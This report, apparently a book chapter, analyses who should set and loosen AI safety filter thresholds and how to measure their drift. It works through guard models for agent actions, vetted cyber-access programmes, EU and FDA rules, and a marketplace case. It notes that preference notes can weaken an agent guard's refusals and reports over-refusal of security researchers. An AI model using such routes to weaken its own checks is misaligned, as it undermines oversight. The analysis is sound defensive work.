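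On most rows of the table, this tool looks specialised. It has one purpose, the hospital can estimate how often patients mention self-harm, and its users are clinicians who answer to a regulator. The hospital should therefore control the self-harm filter on incoming messages. This doesn't justify letting it loosen the filters for hate speech or weapons, which are unrelated to triage. The hospital may also want to keep a strict self-harm filter on the model's replies to patients.

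In validation, the triage tool still resembles a general-purpose system, because the provider tested the model but not the tool, and the hospital didn't build the model. Before the hospital changes the filter, it should test the whole tool on its own messages, including ones in which patients hint at self-harm without naming it. It needs to repeat the test whenever the provider upgrades the model. A clinical safety committee at the hospital could be responsible for the filter's threshold, while a nurse could override a single decision but not write a rule for all later ones.

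### One face-matching system, several purposes

A specialised detector can also serve incompatible aims. Suppose a police force and a shop buy the same face-matching system. The police look for people wanted for violent crimes, who make up 1 in 10,000 passers-by, and missing one is as bad as 1,000 needless stops. The shop looks for people it has banned for stealing, who make up 1 in 1,000 customers, and missing one is as bad as confronting five innocent people.

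The best likelihood-ratio threshold is then about 10 for the police and 200 for the shop, so the shop should require evidence 20 times as strong before it acts, even though the people it is looking for are ten times as common. A single threshold set by the vendor would be badly wrong for at least one of them, just as a single default is for two very different chat applications.

Letting the shop decide wouldn't solve this, because the shop bears the whole loss from theft while the innocent customer bears most of the harm from a false accusation. If the shop bears only a tenth of that harm, its own best ratio is 20, and it will confront far more innocent people than it should. The shop needs its own setting, but someone else needs to limit how weak a match it may act on.

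The number of purposes a system serves and the interests of the person who controls its settings matter more than whether it is called specialised. A vendor that sells one detector to organisations with different aims should validate it and set its limits separately for each aim.

### One guard for agents, with a threshold for each service

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) shows how a developer can build this division of control into the filter. Its guard checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as editing a record or sending an email, and either executes it, asks the user or refuses. The deployer can move the boundary between executing and asking, but cannot change the rule for refusing.

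The guard gives each of the three choices a probability. If refusing is the most probable, it refuses, whatever the deployer has set. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action if q is at least as high as the threshold. A higher threshold therefore means more questions and a stricter guard.

Suppose the guard gives an action a probability of 0.50 for executing, 0.30 for asking and 0.20 for refusing. Then q is 0.625. Chen and colleagues give thresholds of 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a support-ticket system. The guard would ask before taking this action in the password manager and execute it in the other two. If the probabilities were instead 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, it would refuse in all three.

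They trained the guard on 7,767 examples and tested it on another 1,436. With one threshold of 0.68 for everything, it executed 5 percent of the actions it should have asked about, and asked about 5 percent of those it should have executed. The best general-purpose models in the comparison made considerably more errors overall, but they had not been trained on these labels.

The refusal rule is fixed, so a deployer can neither loosen nor tighten it. The guard refused 92.7 percent of the actions it should have refused and let through about 1 in 14. No threshold changes those figures.

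The three thresholds show that one guard can suit several services without retraining, but they are no guide to what a deployer should choose. Chen and colleagues found them by trying many values on test data and, for each service, taking the one with the lowest sum of the two error rates. This method ignores how bad each error is. If the guard's probabilities are accurate, a threshold of 0.78 is right when a wrongly executed action is about 3.5 times as bad as a needless question. Few companies would accept that ratio for their passwords. If they thought a wrongly executed action was 100 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.99. A threshold of 0.38 is right when a needless question is about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongly executed action.

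Chen and colleagues acknowledge that operators must set the threshold by hand for each service, and may need some trial and error. For the password manager, the security team could set the threshold and then lock it.

Even with the threshold locked, the guard's decisions could still change, because it also reads notes on the user's preferences. A note that approves a routine task in advance can lead the system to carry out the task instead of asking first. In a test with 100 examples, conflicting or outdated notes cut the guard's accuracy from 87 to 81 percent and the share of correct refusals from 92 to 88 percent. The fall in correct refusals may amount to a single case, but a company that controls the threshold should also decide who may write the notes and when they expire.

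### Floors and approvals

Commercial providers already grade control in a similar way. Google lets developers switch off some of Gemini's filters, such as the one for harassment, but keeps its child-safety filter and its protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons on for everyone. This makes sense because a developer who misjudges the harassment filter will mostly harm the application's own users, while help with a weapon could harm anyone.

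Microsoft requires customers to get approval before they switch a filter off. They have to apply separately to change abuse monitoring, which Microsoft uses to look for misuse of the service. The separation is sensible, because a customer may have a good reason to switch off a filter but not to stop Microsoft from looking at what gets through.

The weak point is the restriction to customers that a Microsoft account team manages or that belong to an eligible programme. In *Azure OpenAI API content filtering problems*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a customer named Andy Bell wrote in May 2026 that Microsoft had turned his company down, giving the reason "Unmanaged". An account manager gives Microsoft someone to call when things go wrong. But account size is a poor guide to how often a customer's requests are harmful, and a small clinic may have a better case for a looser filter than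 a large retailer.

Users can also misunderstand the settings they are free to change. Microsoft's overview of its guardrails describes "low" as the least restrictive level and "high" as the most restrictive, but "low" flags content of low severity and above, while "high" flags only the most severe content. A customer who trusted the overview and wanted more protection would choose "high", which gives the least.

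### Looser filters for vetted users

Security researchers need to do many of the things criminals do, such as finding a weakness in a program and proving that an attacker could use it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of these researchers found that the leading AI models often refused their requests. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by loosening some safeguards for people they have vetted.

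A simple calculation supports this approach. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests from the public is malicious and that a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. The filter should then block a request if it is at least about 2 times as likely to be sent by a malicious user as by a benign one. If vetting reduces the malicious share to 1 in 20,000, this threshold rises to about 40, and a much looser filter for vetted researchers benefits everyone, not only them. But if a more capable model makes each miss ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 4. Vetting may therefore justify a looser filter on an older model but hardly any loosening on the newest one.

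OpenAI's current terms follow this pattern. Its Daybreak programme has two tiers above the standard one. Approved individuals and organisations can join Blue, which is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Red is for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems, and individuals can't apply. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Red reduces them on GPT-6.2 Astra, where Blue members get the standard safeguards.

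After approval, an administrator still has to enable access for particular people or projects before any safeguards are loosened. In OpenAI's programming app, the user then also has to turn on a switch that is off by default. OpenAI has also made the default stricter for developers who connect their own software. With some earlier models, a request that didn't name a tier got the loosest one available, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, it gets the standard safeguards.

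Individuals need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Nobody may pass this access on to customers or build it into a public product. That ban matters as much as the vetting, because requests from the public would raise the share of malicious requests again.

Loosening the filter may also change less than the user expects. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with the ordinary filters and 2.0 percent with Blue access, which removes those filters. It refused the rest because of its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only in Red, completed 95 percent. These requests were unusually risky, so the test doesn't show how much Blue helps with everyday defence. It does show that a provider can let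 users remove the filter and still keep most of the protection, as long as the provider also controls the model's training.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on 6 October 2026, has three tiers. The lowest is open to security staff and to individuals such as independent researchers. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and covers up to 75 people per organisation. The highest is for testing systems such as power grids, and covers up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. An organisation with too many users loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within its limit. Every tier forbids some acts, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

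Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. In effect, users accept more monitoring in exchange for less blocking. This arrangement suits cases where the provider can stop an offender before they do much harm, but it offers little protection if a single request is enough to cause a disaster.

On Anthropic's Team plan, approval covers every user, and administrators can't restrict it. A company that applied because two security engineers needed access would also loosen the filter for its sales staff. Enterprise customers can assign access by role, which is much better because they can limit it to the employees whose work justified the approval.

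OpenAI also uses its contract to try to make users care about harm to others. The terms for its cyber programme let OpenAI suspend a customer without a refund, and they require a customer who breaks them to cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. Like professional liability, this requirement works only when somebody can trace the harm to the customer. The harm must also come from breaking the terms, so a researcher whose permitted work goes wrong pays nothing under this clause.

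For biology, OpenAI puts more weight on how the organisation is run. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who oversees its use. Members must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These requirements give the organisation a reason and a way to notice misuse that was missed, which vetting individuals doesn't.

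These schemes check who members are and what they intend, but none requires members to show that they can set a threshold well. The provider still decides how loose each tier is. This division is reasonable while the main danger is a malicious user, but it would work poorly in a hospital, where nearly everyone means well and the danger is that someone misjudges false alarms.

### When changing a filter changes the user's legal position

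A user who modifies a system can become legally responsible for it. Under the EU AI Act, this depends mainly on whether the change is a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include tools for emergency triage and many uses of face matching by police. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

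The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a change as substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in its assessment of the system and it affects whether the system complies. A change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system also counts. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and treats the changed system as a new one that needs a new assessment.

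The Act has no special rule for thresholds. If the provider's assessment covered a range of settings, a hospital that stays within it makes no substantial modification. If the hospital goes so far outside that range that the system no longer meets the accuracy requirement, it has probably made one. Article 25 then makes the hospital the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. The same test applies to an exemption or a rewritten policy.

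This gives the original provider much influence over who controls the filter. Permitting a wide range of settings takes more testing, while a narrow range leaves responsibility with any user who needs a setting outside it. Before signing the contract, a buyer should therefore ask which settings the assessment covers.

Deployers also have duties when a change isn't substantial. Under Article 26, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Moving a threshold against the instructions can breach these duties even if the system still complies.

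Under a separate rule for systems that keep learning, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the initial assessment. A provider could plan for a filter to retrain on a hospital's confirmed errors, within stated limits on how far detection may fall. A hospital that retrained the filter without such a plan would have much less protection.

A deployer can also become a provider without changing a filter. If a hospital turns a general-purpose chat system into a tool for emergency triage, the new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the hospital is treated as its provider under Article 25. This rule does not apply to a developer who switches off a filter in a tool for novelists, because that tool isn't high-risk.

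These duties don't bind anyone yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover a different case, in which someone modifies a general-purpose model itself. As a rule, the modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Moving a threshold involves no training, so it never makes the modifier a provider, and retraining a filter hardly ever will. Training Safety Sentry took at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by a standard estimate. If the modifier can't find out how much computing power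 the original model took, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is about 3 × 10²² operations, some 10,000 times the estimate for Safety Sentry.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to safety. The retraining experiments suggest that a few thousand examples can damage a guard model's judgement. A deployer could remove most of a general-purpose model's protection while staying far below the computing limit.

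In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device's software in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. A plan can cover retraining or a new threshold. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For a change outside the plan, the maker has to assess whether it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, apply again.

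These plans govern only what the manufacturer does. A nurse who changes an oxygen alarm limit within the range in the device's instructions is using the device as authorised, and needs no plan or application. A hospital that rewrites the software might count as a remanufacturer and take on some of a manufacturer's obligations. But the FDA's rules leave everyday loosening of alarms to the hospital, which has to decide who may change the limits and how far.

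## Measuring drift and limiting it

A hospital or company that has decided who may change a filter still needs to know the combined effect of the changes. Each change may have seemed reasonable to the person who made it, so a gradual loss of protection is easy to overlook unless somebody measures the whole filter.

### A monitoring procedure

The deployer should start by logging every change, including exemptions, standing permissions, muted alerts and edits to a written policy as well as threshold changes. Each entry should include the date, the person responsible, the reason, the old and new settings, and, in words as well as numbers, whether the filter became stricter or looser.

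Storing the filter's scores along with its verdicts also lets an analyst work out later how a different threshold would have changed those verdicts. OpenAI suggests using the scores from its moderation service for audit trails and human review, and notes that a check can fail and return an error instead of a score. The log should include a count of these errors, because an application that treats a missing score as a pass lets content through unfiltered whenever a check fails.

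A log of filter changes can show a one-sided pattern early. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten the filter, there would be about a 1 in 800 chance that at least 17 of 20 changes loosened it. But justified corrections to a filter that started out too strict would produce the same pattern, so a one-sided log is only a reason to test the filter.

To measure drift, the deployer runs a fixed set of harmful and harmless cases through the live application from an ordinary account, with every exemption active. Testing the provider's default settings would miss users' changes. The cases should also resemble the deployment's own traffic. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, review 100 studies of AI and young people, including one of a detector for sexual risk. Its developers had trained it on conversations with adults posing as minors, and it did badly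 on young people's real messages.

The number of cases depends on how small a fall the deployer wants to notice. If p₁ is the old detection rate, p₂ the new one and p̄ their average, each round needs about

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

harmful cases. For a fall from 90 to 80 percent, that is about 200. With that many, the deployer has an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall, and a 5 percent chance of seeing a significant difference when nothing has changed. Noticing a fall from 90 to 85 percent takes about 690 cases. If the same cases go through in both rounds, about 110 can be enough for the larger fall, provided that few verdicts change in the other direction. These numbers apply to each category of harm separately, so a deployer that wants to notice a fall in any one of five categories needs five sets.

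If a filter misses none of n harmful test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because a filter with that miss rate has a 5 percent chance of catching all n. With 200 cases, this upper limit is about 1.5 percent.

The fixed set only tests whether the filter still catches harms the deployer already knows about, so reviewers also need to read a random sample of what the filter let through. The sample is good for finding new kinds of harm but poor for measuring how common they are. Suppose somebody switches off the hypothetical chat filter, so that one passed request in 1,000 is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would still contain no harmful requests 37 percent of the time, and reviewers would have to read about 3,000 before finding none was good evidence that the filter was working. If harm is concentrated in the requests that exemptions let through, sampling separately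 from each exemption takes less reading. The experiments with blue dots suggest that reviewers' standards can also change as harmful cases become rarer, so the sample should include some old cases with their labels hidden.

Finally, the deployer should follow the same users over time, because a changing mix of users can look like drift or hide it. This may have happened in the Claude Code figures. In each round, the deployer should compare only the teams that were also in the previous round, and count new and departed teams separately.

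This work is expensive for small organisations. Saha and colleagues describe studies in which staff had to retest safeguards whenever the underlying model changed. Organisations that couldn't afford repeated fine-tuning fell back on fixed content that people had checked. A provider would save its customers much of this effort by running the tests for them, but it would need to know each customer's exemptions to test the system as configured.

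### Finding out why detection fell

Detection can fall because users changed the filter, the provider updated it, or the traffic changed. Provider updates are easy to mistake for drift because they can loosen a filter without changing any of its settings.

OpenAI warns that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration, and that need has already arisen. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a model whose scores OpenAI had calibrated to reflect the likelihood of each harm. Perspective API, a service that rates text for toxicity, also changed its scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a comparison in which a measure of the toxicity of GPT-3's outputs fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when researchers rescored them with a later version. Perspective's scores generally fell over time, so a deployer who kept the same threshold would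 probably have blocked less.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured this effect for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal state. Shire and Kim set each threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a newer version without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In nine more comparisons, which used different kinds of update and a different input format, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent.

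The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. A deployer who checked only the ranking would have found nothing wrong, so the test has to measure errors at the threshold in use. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within about 4 percent of its target, without any new labels. The false-alarm rate doesn't measure what share of harmful prompts the probe catches at the new threshold, so the deployer also needs the harmful test cases.

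An update like the worst one could also cause users to loosen the filter. If false alarms became 15 times as common overnight, users would have good reason to add exemptions. Those exemptions would remain even if the provider corrected the threshold a month later.

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that small simulated changes to a model's numerical representations of text made the classifiers that read them collapse, and it recommends retraining those classifiers with every model update. The real updates that Shire and Kim tested did much less damage to the ranking, which suggests that resetting the threshold will often be enough for probes. The deployer still has to test after each update to check whether resetting it was enough.

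Users of commercial filters may not know that the filter has been updated. In *Updates to content filtering*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Donoher (2025) described a prompt that turned workplace incident reports into structured data. In July, the filter blocked the prompt about 60 percent of the time for suspected self-harm. By mid-August the prompt always passed, although Donoher had changed nothing. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no change log for the classifier. If the filter had stopped mistaking descriptions of injuries for self-harm, the change was a correction. The 60 percent figure also shows that the same text can get different verdicts, so a deployer should run each test case several times.

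In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), another thread on the forum, a developer at LG Electronics reported that requests for technology news and for news about Yemen used to be blocked as highly violent but now passed. The developer asked whether the filter had become more accurate, had become too lax or was faulty. Microsoft's staff shared recommended settings and closed the case without giving a cause. The two requests look harmless, so letting them through was probably right, but they don't show whether the filter also began to let more harmful requests through. Testing a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the change could have shown that.

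A deployer can separate the three causes by running samples of old and new traffic under the old and new settings, with the old and new versions of the filter. If only the settings differ between two runs, users' changes explain any difference in results. Running all eight combinations also shows whether the causes interact, as when a new kind of fraud uses a phrase that a user exempted months earlier.

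Microsoft's service makes part of this easy, because a developer can choose a filter configuration for each request and can therefore test the same message under two sets of settings. Old filter versions are harder to get. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration. After that, a deployer that has stored its old scores can still apply new thresholds and exemptions to them, but it can't find out how the old version would score new traffic.

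### What the remedies cost

There is little direct evidence about which remedies keep a filter effective. Saha and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed had evaluated only 18 percent of risk-safeguard pairings, and that none had evaluated a safeguard after users had had a chance to adapt. They focused mainly on young people who learn to get around protections, and searched mostly human-computer interaction research. But the gap matters just as much for changes that users are allowed to make, because a trial that ends in the first week can't detect later drift.

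A more precise detector gives users less reason to loosen it. If the hypothetical chat filter's d′ rose from 2 to 3, the best setting for everyone would produce 42 false alarms per 1,000 requests instead of 89 and catch 90 percent of harmful requests instead of 74. A larger share of drivers left their lane systems on after carmakers redesigned them, which suggests the same effect. Improving a detector takes labelled data, training and testing, and the provider pays for most of this.

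Showing predictive values beside the control takes less work. Students in the production-line experiments lost the fewest points when they had these values, and *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* recommends showing them wherever they can be computed. *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"*, an entry in Wikimedia Phabricator, the software tracker for Wikipedia and related projects, explains why a raw score isn't enough. For one classifier of edits, about 95 percent of alerts were correct at a threshold of 93 percent "probability", and a patroller who wanted to catch 90 percent of the worst vandalism would have to look up a different threshold. The deployer has to label cases to produce the predictive values, and has to update the values when the base rate changes. For rare harms, the display should also show how many more cases each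 looser setting would miss.

A floor still works when users know the consequences and would prefer a looser setting anyway, but it also blocks legitimate uses that need a looser setting. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes floors for Model Armor, which filters traffic to and from AI models. Developers can't save filter settings that are less strict than the floor. But anyone with permission to edit a project's floor can replace the one it inherits from the company, or disable it, so the company has to withhold that permission from the people the floor is meant to restrain. Settings that developers saved before the floor existed may also be less strict than the floor, and Google Cloud flags these for customers on its higher security tiers.

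Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a floor that is harder to remove. Its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes how a company can impose a filter on all its accounts from a central account. The other accounts can't modify the filter, though the company can assign different filters to different teams. AWS charges for each filter a company enforces, and an administrator who enters the wrong identifier can leave teams unable to use the models. Neither Google nor Amazon reports in these documents whether floors reduce harm.

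Settings that expire or reset restore protection without anyone having to remember to do it. Carmakers already use this approach for lane-keeping assist, which steers a car back towards the middle of its lane. Haghani, Vij and colleagues (2025), in *Driver assist technology saves lives*, explain that it usually switches itself back on the next time the driver starts the car. Nearly 45 percent of drivers still report having turned it off. A reset limits each decision to disable the system to one trip, but drivers who dislike it can turn it off again. The survey figure doesn't show how often they do, so it's unclear how much protection the reset restores.

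The main drawback of having chat filter exemptions expire is the staff time needed to review them. A company with 50 exemptions that each last 90 days has about 200 renewals a year to consider. If staff renew them all without looking, that time is wasted. The company can reduce this risk by showing reviewers what each exemption has let through since its last renewal.

Hospitals offer a precedent for requiring a second approver. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* distinguishes soft stops, which a clinician can usually dismiss by acknowledging them, from hard stops, which block a dangerous order. Some hard stops lift only after the clinician has consulted an expert such as a pharmacist. A filter could hold a large loosening until a second person agrees to it. This only helps if the approver learns about misses. Otherwise, the approver may simply share the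 user's reasons for loosening the filter, as the police chiefs who approved a looser face-matching threshold wanted the same leads as their officers. A nurse also can't wait until Monday for an approver to let her silence a faulty alarm, so urgent changes should take effect at once and lapse unless someone approves them. If requests were frequent, approvers would probably start to approve them reflexively, as people seem to do with an AI agent's permission prompts.

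Narrower exemptions let through less harm for each complaint they resolve. An exemption can apply to one script instead of every Python program, or to one trusted sender instead of everyone who uses a certain phrase. But the deployer then has more rules to maintain, and some users will still complain because the exemption doesn't cover them. Uber's experience with a more precisely worded list of allowed requests suggests that exemptions can be made more precise without much loss of convenience.

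When users face a long series of approval prompts, a classifier can check the actions and ask users only about the doubtful ones. Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands that a fairly ordinary classifier could do better. But careful users lose a check that worked for them, and the classifier has its own threshold, which users can loosen.

### When strict limits backfire

Many providers worry that if they don't let users loosen a filter a little, users will switch it off or move to a product without one. Some evidence supports this worry. In the gambling experiments, doubling the charge for a moderately risky option pushed people towards the very risky one. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022) reviews studies of medical staff whose software didn't fit the way they worked. Staff devised workarounds that often put patients at risk.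 Saha and colleagues also caution that abrupt restrictions on AI companions may push young people to other systems.

The objection is strongest when the filter blocks something users have to do and they can easily switch to an unfiltered alternative. It is weaker when the limits leave a legitimate way to do the task, or when users can't choose another product, as in most hospitals. It is also weaker when the alternatives are much less capable, because a malicious user who switches to one can do less damage.

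Users of the hypothetical chat filter bear a tenth of the harm from misses and would choose a likelihood ratio of 20, which gives a total loss to everyone of 352 per 1,000 requests. A floor at a ratio of 2 reduces that loss to 217 if all users stay. Each user who leaves for an unfiltered product raises it, because the loss without a filter is 500. The floor still gives a lower total loss than the users' preferred ratio unless more than about 48 percent of them leave.

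A milder floor could work better. With a floor at a ratio of 7, these users' own cost is just under 50, compared with 50 without a filter, so they have no reason to leave, and everyone's cost is about 269. The stricter floor does better only if fewer than about 18 percent of users would leave because of it. A provider that doesn't know how many would leave could start with the milder floor, then tighten it for some customers and count how many leave.

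This calculation assumes that changing products takes no effort. In practice, users would have to learn a new product and move their data, so many would put up with a stricter floor. But some of those who stay will send their sensitive requests elsewhere, so a provider can't assume that everyone who stays is protected.

### Six months at the furniture marketplace

Suppose the used-furniture marketplace from the earlier example starts monitoring its fraud filter in January. It collects 400 fraudulent and 2,000 honest messages as a fixed test set and runs them through the live system after every change. The log below covers the first half of the year.

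| Month | Change | Made by | Direction | Fraudulent test messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None | | | 300 of 400 |
| February | Exempt a common phrase about deposits | A moderator | Looser | 240 |
| March | Exempt invoices from registered shops | The same moderator | Looser | 240 |
| April | New filter version, without notice | The provider | Slightly stricter | 248 |
| May | Exempt a common phrase about couriers | Another moderator | Looser | 232 |

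The detection rate fell from 75 to 60 percent in February, but the marketplace had not decided in advance how large a fall would require action. The number of honest test messages the filter held fell from 29 to 16 over the whole period, complaints dropped, and nobody intervened. In June, refund claims rose, and the marketplace investigated.

Reviewers first read 3,000 randomly chosen messages that the filter let through. They find two frauds, which is too few to estimate a rate, but both mention a courier. The marketplace then collects 200 fraudulent messages from June. It takes them from accounts that banks or buyers have confirmed as fraudulent, whether or not the filter held the messages, so the selection doesn't depend on the filter's decisions.

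The provider has withdrawn the old filter version, but the marketplace kept that version's scores for the January messages, so it can replay six of the eight combinations and measure the detection rate in each.

| Fraudulent messages | Filter version | January settings | June settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's | Old, from stored scores | 75% | 56% |
| January's | New | 77% | 58% |
| June's | New | 70% | 48% |

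Most of the loss comes from the moderators' exemptions, which lowered detection by 19 points on January's fraud and by 22 on June's. The provider's update raised detection by 2 points, so it didn't contribute to the loss. June's fraud may also be harder to detect, since detection under the January settings is 7 points lower for June's messages than for January's, but with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance.

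The marketplace estimates that one in 100 missed fraudulent messages succeeds and costs a buyer $200, so each missed message costs $2 on average. It estimates that delaying an honest message costs 8 cents. An exemption is therefore worthwhile if it frees more than 25 honest messages for each additional fraudulent message it lets through. There are 20 fraudulent messages a day, so each one in the June sample represents a tenth of a message a day.

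| Exemption | Honest messages freed per day | Frauds it let through, of 200 | Honest messages freed per fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 40 | 26 | 15 |
| Shop invoices | 60 | 0 | At least 200 |
| Couriers | 25 | 18 | 14 |

The exemption for shop invoices is a correction. It let through none of the 200 frauds, so it could be letting through at most about 1.5 percent of fraud, or 0.3 messages a day. The exemption for deposits weakened the filter from the start. The exemption for couriers let through only 16 of January's 400 frauds. At about 31 honest messages per fraud, that would have made it worthwhile, but fraudsters have since begun to write about couriers more often.

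The marketplace would have approved the three exemptions if it had judged them together, because the good one makes up for the two bad ones. In total, they free 125 honest messages a day and let through 4.4 frauds, or about 28 honest messages per fraud.

The marketplace deletes the deposit exemption, keeps the one for shop invoices and limits the courier exemption to sellers with at least ten completed sales. In a replay of June's messages, the filter now catches 69 percent of the fraud, almost as much as under the January settings, and holds 80 fewer honest messages a day than it did in January.

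Moderators may still add exemptions on the spot, but each one now expires after 14 days unless the head of fraud, who sees the refund claims, renews it. She must also approve any change that would take detection on the January set below 70 percent, from its original 75. Sandoval and Topcu use a similar rule for retrained filters, with limits on both misses and false alarms. The team chose the ten-sale limit in the narrower courier exemption after looking at June's fraud, so it will test the exemption on July's before the head of fraud renews it.
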